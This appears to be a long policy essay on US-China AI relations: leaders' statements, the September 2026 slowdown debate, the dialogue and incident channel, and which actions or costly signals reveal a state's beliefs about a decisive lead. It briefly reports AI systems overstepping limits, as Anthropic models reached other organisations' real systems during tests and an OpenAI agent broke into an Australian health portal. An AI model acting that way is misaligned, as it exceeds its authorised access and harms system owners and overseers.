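Outsiders can judge what American and Chinese leaders believe about AI only from public statements and from what each side accuses the other of hiding. They cannot yet check those statements against internal files, as historians can with Stalin's statements about the atomic bomb. An official who calls AI important may mean that it will make a country richer, that it is dangerous, or that a lead in it would be decisive. These beliefs need not go together. A government might fear AI because it thinks nobody can control it, and for the same reason doubt that anyone could use it to dominate the world. Of the three beliefs, only the belief that a lead would be decisive gives a state much more to gain from a secret programme.

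### Washington talks about winning

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and one of the administration's leading officials on AI, has come close to calling a lead in AI decisive. In June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk was "China getting ahead of us", which he ranked above safety and job losses, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September, at an event held by the news site Breitbart, he said that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

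A permanent lead that makes everything else irrelevant sounds much like a decisive advantage. But Bessent did not say what China would do with its lead or how quickly it might get one, so a Chinese analyst could not tell from his words whether he expects a fast takeoff or a slow economic defeat. He also did not say how likely a Chinese lead was, and he has sounded calmer about the present gap. In November he guessed that China's home-grown AI chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These remarks are consistent, since an outcome can be both disastrous and unlikely, but a verification standard depends on how likely the outcome is as well as how bad it would be.

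President Trump also talks about AI as a race, and he has dismissed most warnings about its dangers. On 13 September he likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" and said the scenarios they raise will not happen. He said the United States was ahead of China and that whoever wins the race "wins". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) recounts these remarks from a Reuters report. Trump also talked that day about putting guardrails in place, but eleven days later he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) described the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

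On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. According to 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, he complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The new name covers all AI, so an American official who says "super intelligence" may not mean superintelligence in the usual sense, and a foreign listener could easily read too much into the phrase.

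Bessent and Trump were also taking part in a domestic debate about whether to restrict AI. State legislators were proposing limits on data centres at a record pace because of complaints about electricity prices, water use and noise, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted an immediate pause in AI development. Trump aimed his warnings about losing to China largely at people who wanted to restrict data centres or slow AI down. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, similarly said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. All these statements were probably meant mainly for Americans. They may still have been sincere, but an official who privately thought AI was just a useful business tool would have had the same reason to make them.

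### Beijing talks about control

Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology that brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. Calling AI strategic treats it as a matter of national power, but a government can describe semiconductors or energy the same way without thinking a lead would let it dictate terms to everyone else.

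Xi's speech of 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, was more about safety. A commentary for the state news agency Xinhua by 魏, 周 and colleagues (2026), *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二*, quotes him as saying that AI should be a trusted tool and must always remain under human control. He compared AI to a legendary horse that should run both fast and steadily, and called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency plans. He also urged countries to oppose overuse of the idea of national security in AI and any state that puts its own security above that of others. He was probably thinking of American export controls.

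China's Foreign Ministry has mostly described AI as a shared benefit. In May 2026 its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, should work together so that AI contributes to human progress, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In November, when a reporter asked about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine other countries, spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles around it, as the state-run China News Service reported in 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

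In these statements, Chinese officials treated AI as economically important and, especially in Xi's case, as dangerous, but they did not claim that the leading country would dominate the others. Chinese state media and scholars have been less restrained. In October the state broadcaster's programme called the threat from AI comparable to that from nuclear weapons in several respects, and perhaps harder to manage. The programme was mainly about accidents rather than decisive power, and its examples were American. In one, US forces prepared to board a merchant ship after an analyst's chatbot misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. In another, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal. The comparison with nuclear weapons therefore also made the United States look reckless.

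A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai discussed power more directly in May 2026, describing AI as a foundational technology with major economic, military and geopolitical implications. It also said no country would be immune to AI's risks. Chinese academics can evidently write about AI as a source of national power, so the Foreign Ministry's silence on the subject seems more likely to be deliberate than a sign that people in China have not considered it. This does not show that the ministry's superiors think a lead in AI would be decisive, because a technology can have major military uses without giving anyone that much power.

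### The September debate about slowing down

The two countries' suspicions became public in September 2026, when prominent people in the American AI industry called for AI development to slow down. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had crossed the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic that week wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with him and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%.

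Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views. But Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow down only as much as they could without losing the American lead over China. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He told CBS News that his proposal's "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

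Answering for China's Foreign Ministry on 14 September, Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance and serve nobody's interest. He neither called the dangers imaginary nor welcomed a slowdown.

Commentators in Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Chinese state, were blunter. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying that American companies wanted to slow their competitors because Chinese models were improving fast. "No company will actually slow down," he said. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Xin Qiang, a Fudan University scholar whom Chen interviewed for the same newspaper, argued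 more carefully that American leaders feared China would catch up if they slowed down, and that this fear was pushing safety and long-term risks aside. Global Times chose these experts and published their comments within three days, so the comments are better evidence of the position the newspaper wanted to take than of the range of Chinese opinion.

The best evidence for the accusation is Amodei's own proposal. It would slow AI only as far as American companies can stay ahead, and it would cut China off from chips, so it would preserve the American lead if it worked as he hoped. Qi also cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the gap in overall performance between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. Such a small gap could make a leader anxious, but it is hard to translate into military or economic terms. It is compatible with Finke's estimate that China is about seven months behind.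 A seven-month lag would matter little if AI improves gradually, but a great deal in a fast takeoff.

The accusation is weaker as an account of what the American government was doing. If the government had been using warnings of catastrophe to hold China back, its president would probably not have told the world that no catastrophe would happen. Global Times accounted for this by treating both the call to slow down and the refusal to do so as containment. But if American warnings and American dismissals fit that explanation equally well, neither is evidence for it.

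Continued racing also doesn't prove that the warnings are insincere. A frightened company or country may still race because it expects its rival to, as in Katzke and Futerman's account. Amodei faced this kind of dilemma. Most of the frightened people also weren't in charge. Amodei and Hubinger can't order American companies to stop, and Trump, who has much more power to do so, said he was not worried. Hubinger's estimate is particularly hard to explain as a plan to contain China, since it was about the product his own employer sells.

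### What Americans suspect about Beijing

According to Seth, Bessent said in June that China was interested in talks because the United States was ahead in AI, and he concluded that the United States had to keep its lead. Some Americans go further and regard Beijing's language about safety as insincere, or as a way to slow the United States down. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank that favours talks, accepts that scepticism about official dialogue with China is appropriate and notes that some former US officials share it.

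Xi's July speech gives this suspicion some support. He called for human control of AI but also attacked the use of national security to justify restrictions. If the United States took all his advice, it would presumably sell China more chips. But his safety proposals, which were for monitoring, warning systems and emergency plans, would do little to slow anyone down, and he wanted AI to keep advancing quickly. The Xinhua commentary adds that making AI trustworthy does not mean putting it in shackles.

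The September debate also fits poorly with the theory that Beijing wants to slow the United States down. The heads of America's top AI companies had publicly asked for a slower pace. A government trying to hold back the United States could have praised them, quoted them at the United Nations and offered to discuss terms. China's Foreign Ministry instead complained of fear-mongering. Amodei's conditions may explain this, because China has little reason to applaud a plan designed to keep it behind. Beijing's response to a call for an equal slowdown would be a better test. Sanders's demand for an immediate pause came closer to such a call, but he was speaking to Americans.

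The charge that China's concern about AI safety is a performance is harder to assess. China has rules that bind its own companies, including special regulations for generative AI and a revised cybersecurity law that covers AI, so its concern is not only meant for foreign audiences. But these rules also help the authorities control what people read, and a government could adopt all of them without believing that AI might escape human control.

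### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The talks have been modest. The timeline below is based mainly on an account from China's state broadcaster, supplemented by Bessent's description of the latest meeting.

| Date | Place | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | First session of an official AI dialogue, on risks and global governance |
| November 2024 | Lima | Leaders affirm that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
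| May 2026 | Beijing | Leaders agree to hold a dialogue between governments on AI |
| September 2026 | Washington | Leaders agree on a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Leaders agree, according to Bessent, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

After the Geneva session, American officials complained about China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions. More than two years passed before the leaders agreed in Washington on when to hold the next round.

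The two governments then described their September agreement in different words. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Chinese state media announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and two days later Guo was still calling it an AI dialogue. Either Beijing agreed to the American term and ignored it, or the White House overstated what Beijing had agreed to. The dialogue's name matters little, but if one party to a treaty banning work on "superintelligence" used the word for a particular kind of AI and the other used it for every chatbot, they would disagree about what the treaty banned.

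The incident channel was the most practical result. Chris Lehane of OpenAI compared the idea to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Kevin Rudd, global chair of the Asia Society, said he understood the channel was already working. But Berkowitz points out that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two governments would tell each other.

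A hotline does not require the two sides to agree on whether AI is decisive, which probably made it easier to accept. Using it may be harder, because a government that reports a serious incident also reveals something about what its country's models can do. The government may also not learn of the incident in time. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal in June, but the company did not notice until August and did not tell Australia until 10 September.

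On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations what he expected from the next meeting, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides would share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. His tone was far more conciliatory than at the Breitbart event two months earlier. The audiences were different, but reporters covered both events and Chinese officials could read both sets of remarks.

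Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The leaders met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they held hands and hugged briefly but did not settle the dispute over chips.

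At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that might stifle AI, but he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

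The main result Bessent announced the next day was the agreement on military decisions, which he described in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second, narrower version would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets in a small engagement. To verify either version, each country would have to look inside the other's command systems. Bessent mentioned no inspection, and neither his remarks nor the ministry's account, as reported, included a limit on training or a way to check one.

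### Calculated claims and simpler explanations

The incentives described earlier imply that a country that leads in AI and does not want an agreement should play AI down to avoid alarming its rivals, unless it needs alarm to win support at home. The United States is ahead and opposes global rules, yet its Treasury secretary has been raising the alarm. Domestic politics is the most likely reason. There are fights over data centres and calls for a pause, and warnings about China help people who want to build more AI. The same motive explains why Trump plays down the danger of AI but not what there is to gain from it, since warnings of danger help people who want to slow it.

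American officials have also said they are afraid without admitting that they are tempted. If nothing else would matter once China pulled away, a Chinese official could reasonably draw the same conclusion about the United States pulling away. Bessent presents an American lead as a source of safety, and in November he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He may sincerely believe that the United States would use its lead well. Xi's objection to states that put their own security above others' is an answer to this kind of argument.

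China's Foreign Ministry talks about AI in terms of human progress, not world power, which fits the motive of a laggard that wants to avoid export controls. But the ministry has a simpler reason to talk this way: it wants support from developing countries and insists on a central role for the United Nations, as Guo did again in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Sincere doubt could also explain why China's statements don't mention decisive leads, since Delaney finds influential people in China less convinced than Americans that current methods will produce superintelligence. Whether China's spending and planning match its statements is a separate question.

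A statement is most informative when it goes against the speaker's interest, and few of these statements do. Trump's admission in Shenzhen that AI has harmful elements is a small exception because it weakens his case against regulation, though he may only have been polite to his host. Guo's refusal to welcome the slowdown is more useful evidence, since it suggests that Beijing cared more about rejecting an American lead than about using American fears to reduce that lead.

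Neither government has yet had to say how reliably an agreement must detect secret training runs. Until one does, nobody can catch it demanding near-certain detection to wreck the talks, or accepting light checks so it can cheat. A concrete proposal would test whether the US administration believes what Bessent said. If it does, it should want inspectors in Chinese data centres, and Beijing would then ask to send its own inspectors to data centres in Virginia and Texas.

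## Can a state's real belief be read from what it does?

A government can say what it likes about AI, but a rival can also watch some of its decisions about what to buy, whom to guard and what to give away. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence states use to judge each other into signals and indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from a shared understanding, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers think is too closely tied to the truth to fake.

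Observers can be wrong about what a state's actions reveal. Jervis pointed out that a state can try to manipulate an index once it learns that its rivals treat it as one. The American plan to fake a missile-defence hit was such an attempt, since Soviet observers would have taken the explosion as physical proof of a hit.

Most of what states do on AI is more likely to be misread than faked. A gigawatt data centre is hard to fake, but a satellite picture doesn't show whether the government behind it expects to dominate the world, sell cloud services or meet a regional growth target. An action is good evidence of a belief only if a government without that belief would be unlikely to do the same.

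### What AI conduct gives away

Computing budgets are the easiest behavior to measure, but corporate budgets mainly show what companies expect to earn. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that Americans are more convinced of AI's importance than the Chinese. Chinese companies have less capital and can't freely buy the best American chips, so they might spend less even if their government were certain that AI would be decisive.

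How a country distributes its chips may be better evidence of what it believes about AI than how many it owns. In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China was racing to build AGI. The believer argued that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. The sceptic replied that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across smaller sites, many of them underused. A government that expected the largest training run to decide the balance of power would probably have concentrated them in a few large clusters.

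The reverse inference is less safe. DigiChina's *Forum* on China's 15th Five-Year Plan describes how local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard for demand or the capacity of the local grid. The plan gives central planners more control over where new data centres go. Beijing may therefore concentrate its computing over the next few years to stop wasting money, whatever it believes about takeoff.

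A state's purchases of foreign chips are a test of how urgently it is pursuing AGI. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, argues that a government racing to build AGI would have rushed to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could. Beijing instead tried to balance imports against support for its own chipmakers. This fits a belief that AI will be decisive in fifteen years much better than a belief that the contest will be over in two, because a country in a long contest needs a supply that nobody can cut off. In his testimony, Chan compares China's semiconductor programme to the Manhattan Project, and domestic chips made up 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025. A large stockpile of foreign chips would suggest more urgency, though fear of the next export ban would explain it just as well.

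Chan also expects a racing government to stop its laboratories from publishing models that anyone can download. China's leading laboratories still publish theirs. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the Shanghai conference in July, notes that laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, though the press reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. But a state that is behind gains users abroad by keeping its models open, and it gives away nothing that the leader lacks. Even if it thought AI would be decisive, it might therefore stay open until it had something worth hiding. A decision to close the models would be stronger evidence of Beijing's beliefs, because China would be giving up some of that advantage. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that restrictions would make Chinese models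 less appealing and could reduce their popularity worldwide.

On 28 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives in China now needed Beijing's permission to go abroad, even briefly, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. Leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced travel limits since the start of the year. Two weeks before that report, China had also introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

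But China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and employees of state companies, according to the South Korean site inews24. Officials had also become more worried about losing technology after Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced it to undo. A government that thinks AI is merely valuable has enough reason to restrict its engineers' travel.

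Laboratory security ought to be more informative. A company will pay to protect its trade secrets from competitors, but is reluctant to accept the vetting, isolation and delay needed to keep out a foreign intelligence service unless its government insists. However, outsiders can see the least of the best-guarded laboratories. Preparations to sabotage a rival's training runs have even fewer innocent explanations, though armed forces also study power stations and data centres as targets for ordinary war plans. Governments hide such preparations, so a rival would probably learn of them from its own spies and could not tell the other negotiators how it knew.

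A lack of hostile action is also weak evidence of what a state believes. At a think-tank event described in *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart 2025), Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked why AI had not destabilised US-China relations more. If Xi believed what American laboratories said, Krejsa reasoned, he should find even a tenuous American lead almost intolerable. Xi may not have believed the laboratories. He may also have believed them but expected China to catch up, or authorised a response that nobody has noticed.

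### Adding up the signs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far such signs should move an observer. Suppose an analyst initially gives a 30% chance that a rival government thinks AI is decisive, which is odds of 3 to 7. The rival then builds a huge computing cluster, which is twice as likely if it holds this belief as if it doesn't. That doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or 46%. Next the rival stockpiles chips, which is 1.5 times as likely if it holds the belief. If the two signs are independent, the odds rise to 9 to 7, or 56%.

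However, an industrial policy could produce both signs. Suppose that out of every 100 governments that think AI decisive, 80 would build the cluster and 60 would stockpile chips, and that out of every 100 that don't, 40 would build the cluster and 40 would stockpile chips. These figures give the ratios of 2 and 1.5. If the two decisions are independent within each group, 48 governments in the first group and 16 in the second would do both, a ratio of 3.

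Now suppose that 20 governments in each group do both because of an industrial policy they would have whatever they believed about takeoff. The totals for each sign can stay the same, but the signs now tend to appear together, and 50 believers and 25 others show both. The pair is then only twice as likely among believers as among the others, so the second sign adds nothing and the analyst should stop at 46%. If the analyst knows that the rival has such a policy, neither sign is evidence of its belief, because the policy would have produced both.

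| What the analyst assumes | Believers showing both signs | Others showing both signs | Chance that the rival thinks AI decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two signs are unrelated | 48 in 100 | 16 in 100 | 56% |
| An industrial policy produces both signs in 20 of every 100 governments | 50 in 100 | 25 in 100 | 46% |
| This rival has such a policy | 100 in 100 | 100 in 100 | 30% |

China's case is close to the last row. The Chinese government has had a national plan for AI since 2017, and it also promotes robots, electric cars and domestically made chips. An analyst who counts a new data centre, a chip subsidy and a state investment fund as three signs of belief in a decisive lead may be counting one industrial policy three times.

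Even a genuine rise from 30% to 56% in a government's estimate that its rival thinks AI is decisive might not change the verification standard. Deterring a rival that believes this takes far more monitoring than deterring one that doesn't, so a government that accepts light checks at 30% is already taking a large risk. Evidence about the rival's belief would help most if it brought the estimate close to zero.

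### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

Debate outside China about what Beijing believes is mostly about whether it is pursuing AGI. That is a different question, because a government can want AGI without thinking that whoever gets it first will dominate. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI has gone from a distant research goal to explicit state policy. Chan cites many of the same events but thinks Beijing wants a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet.

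| Date | Event | As evidence that Beijing wants AGI | As evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | National AI plan | Johnson: it made general intelligence a core research target | Chan: it mentions AGI once, in passing |
| May 2023 | Beijing city's measures on general AI | Johnson: the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable | Chan: they offer the usual support for computing, data and applications |
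| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Johnson: Xi tacitly endorsed AGI as attainable | Chan: Xi did not mention AGI |
| August 2025 | "AI+" plan for using AI across the economy | Johnson: it tied AGI-linked goals to 2027, 2030 and 2035 | Chan: it does not refer directly to AGI |

Johnson's best evidence is that Chinese public bodies have set up institutions and programmes to work on AGI. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed an institute for general AI in 2020, the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai launched a programme in April 2025 covering several branches of AGI research. His reading of the AI+ plan is weaker, because the passages he quotes are about agents, foundation models and an "intelligent economy", and "applied AGI" is his own term for these.

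Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI. The Politburo used it in 2023, and Chan relies on a later article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, to show that the leaders meant general-purpose AI. The passage he quotes also calls the technology "strong AI" and describes it as generalising the way people do, but its example is a system that combines text, images and speech, which is much less than an AI that could replace most human thinking. The article therefore doesn't settle what the Politburo meant.

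Chinese spending supports Chan's view. ChinaTalk's sceptic noted that when the industry ministry invited AGI projects after the 2023 meeting, it described data centres with just 1,024 chips and grouped AGI with the metaverse. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, which also had to cover robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. Stargate, an American data-centre venture, intended to spend $100 billion a year. Chinese regulators also moved slowly. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for permission to release it to the public. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy.

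A secret programme might leave a similar public record. Chan replies that a government hiding one would probably have stopped company founders from talking about AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said AGI is his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has described a path beyond it to self-improving superintelligence. Chan also sees no sign that Beijing is taking over Alibaba's and Tencent's data centres. This second argument is stronger, because the companies' customers would notice a takeover. It rules out a sprint that uses most of the country's computing power, but not a smaller project on hidden chips.

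The Chinese companies that do want AGI often seem to expect less from getting there first. At a conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has shown it works. If he is right, the leader's advantage won't last. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute likewise told Thompson, in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. A country that held this view could fund AGI research generously and still think a secret lead was not worth much.

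Some of what looks like ordinary industrial policy may also be AGI research. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden takeoff driven by software. In his testimony, Chan presents robotics as one of China's practical AI races and notes that the company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. On Qian's account, the same robots could be a step towards AGI. But robots need time to gather experience, so a government that expected AGI to arrive this way would have less reason to fear, or hope for, a decisive lead within months.

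Thompson reports that during 2026 China specialists became less certain that the country was uninterested in AGI. In a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May, Liang again showed his commitment to AGI, and Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on AI that directs its own improvement. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that China's leaders now cared about AI far more than any other technology. A year earlier, ChinaTalk had called AI one priority among many.

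In February, Chan found no sign in official statements that Beijing expected an explosive takeoff soon. On 16 November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). The article warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan considered this the strongest language on the subject in a publication this authoritative. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". The warning makes it more likely that people near the top of the Party take fast takeoff seriously. It is much weaker evidence that they think a lead would be decisive,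 because it is about losing control of AI.

The record shows Chinese companies pursuing AGI with help from public bodies. The government's visible actions can all be explained without much difficulty even if it doesn't believe in a decisive lead. An outside analyst could reasonably still think the government is unlikely to hold that belief, but would have less reason to be confident of this at the end of 2026 than at the beginning.

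### Washington under the same tests

By Chan's tests, the US government doesn't seem to think AI is decisive either. It was prepared to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, though Beijing held back imports. It has not taken over the largest American data centres, which belong to private companies. The best American models are mostly closed, but Chan points out that closed models also bring in much more revenue.

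The clearest sign in the other direction is the Biden administration's export controls, imposed in October 2022 and tightened a year later, which made American companies lose sales. Chan writes that some senior officials in that administration thought about AGI as an earlier generation had thought about the atomic bomb, and that this became a key rationale for the controls. That account is better evidence than the controls alone, because a government that only wanted to keep good chips out of Chinese weapons might have imposed similar ones. The Trump administration then let the H200 sales go ahead, but it also tightened the rules again in November 2026. Fear of a decisive Chinese lead would explain the tightening but not the sales, while a trade negotiation could explain both.

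The companies trying to build AGI have shaped much of what Americans believe about it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI was really between American companies, which used the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify it. The companies warned that America would lose unless it built more power stations, scrapped state regulation and gave them access to copyrighted data. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor, though it still spoke of a race.

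This shows that the companies had a motive to spread the belief, but not that they or the officials who listened to them were insincere. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, told Thompson that the people building AI in the West got many of their ideas about it from the science fiction they read when young, which suggests they are more sincere than calculating. Sheehan says Americans interpret every safety incident and solved mathematics problem as a clue to whether AGI is near, while China's leaders look at the same events without that question in mind.

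An official who got the belief from a sales pitch will still act on it, so its origin doesn't affect how tempted the government is to cheat. But the origin does matter to a foreign analyst trying to work out what the government believes. If a laboratory's chief executive, a senator and a White House adviser all say that AGI will decide the century, and the senator and the adviser heard it from the executive, the analyst has only one source. The companies' $650 billion is also mostly evidence about the companies. It shows that they expect AI to be enormously profitable, and their government could agree about that without expecting to dominate anyone.

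### Whose belief, and at what moment?

A state's actions usually come from many people who want different things. ChinaTalk criticised its own question for treating China as a single actor, when some company founders dream of AGI, officials want practical results and investors waver. A ministry that funds general AI and a regulator that holds back a chatbot for months may each be acting on its own beliefs, and averaging the two would describe neither. The US government was similarly divided over its draft chemical weapons treaty in 1984. An analyst needs to know what the people who could order a secret training run believe, and budgets are poor evidence of that because they result from bargaining among everyone else.

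Beliefs about a technology also change, often faster than the conduct that follows from them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a common cycle in which people first overestimate a new technology. After accidents and disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations match what it can do. Union generals in the American Civil War were in the second stage when they distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already good enough to use. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improve steadily and skip the cycle.

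Horowitz writes about particular military uses of AI and explicitly excludes AGI, so the cycle may not apply to it. If it does, a government might order data centres at the height of its enthusiasm and open them several years later, when it no longer expected much from them. A rival watching the construction would then overestimate the government's belief. In the second stage the rival would make the opposite mistake, because a disappointed government may be spending little just before a new model restores its belief. The Chinese investor Allen Zhu dismissed believers in AGI as delusional in 2024, but about a year later he said that DeepSeek had almost made him one. Governments would also find it hard to reach the third stage on whether a lead in AI is decisive, since nobody can learn this from experience until somebody has such a lead.

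Observers' habits also affect which evidence they use to judge a state. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. She found that leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their own impressions of the foreign leaders they met, and on evidence that fitted what they already thought. Intelligence agencies relied on counts of weapons and forces, which they had the staff and expertise to collect. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev partly through their meetings, while his intelligence agencies kept pointing to the Soviet arsenal.

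If the same habits apply to AI, a president would judge Xi's beliefs from an hour's conversation in Shenzhen, and the intelligence agencies would judge them from chip counts and satellite pictures. Both are weak evidence of belief, because the conversation consists of signals and the chips have too many other explanations. The agencies could measure China's computing power very precisely and still know little about what its leaders expect from it.

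Analysts can guard a little against misreading a state by deciding beforehand what would change their minds. Chan, for example, says Washington should take notice if Beijing rushes to import chips, centralises its computing or closes its models. Johnson's argument is harder to test because he counts both frontier research and everyday applications as pursuit of AGI, so little that Beijing could do would count against it. But Beijing can read Chan's list too. While China is behind, it could keep its models open to look uninterested and give up little by doing so. It would give up more by turning away chips, because a government that really expected a fast takeoff would be losing computing power just when it thought it needed it most.

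## Which costly actions and disclosures would make a stated belief credible?

A government that wants a rival to believe what it says about AI can take an action that, if it were lying, would hurt it more than being believed would help it. Political scientists call this a costly signal, though it need not hurt an honest government much.

### Giving up the covert option

A government that says AI is an ordinary technology could support that claim by giving up its own chance to cheat. For instance, it could let foreign inspectors account for every large group of AI chips in the country. Under the payoffs in the first table, a government that sees a 1% chance of a decisive outcome would give up an expected gain of about 4, while one that privately sees a 50% chance would give up 101. If being believed is worth 20 to either government, perhaps because it calms the rival and eases export controls,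 the sincere one gains about 16 overall and the insincere one loses 81. Only the sincere government would make the offer, so the rival can believe a government that makes it.

The rival still doesn't learn the government's exact belief, because any government that puts the chance below about 9% would gain from making the offer. Deterring a government that puts it at 9% takes a 71% chance of detection, compared with 33% for one that puts it at 1%. Planning for the lower figure would be a mistake if the inspectors ever left.

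Inspection also has to remove enough of the covert option's value to deter an insincere government from making the same offer. If it removed only a tenth, that government would lose about 10 and gain 20, so it would still make the offer. With these numbers, inspection has to remove at least a fifth. That is hard to guarantee today, because a government can open all its declared data centres and still hide a cluster elsewhere.

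The offer is most informative when outsiders could see little without it. If a rival's spies already catch more than about 74% of violations, the insincere government's covert option is worth less than 20, and the government can gain by giving up that option and looking honest.

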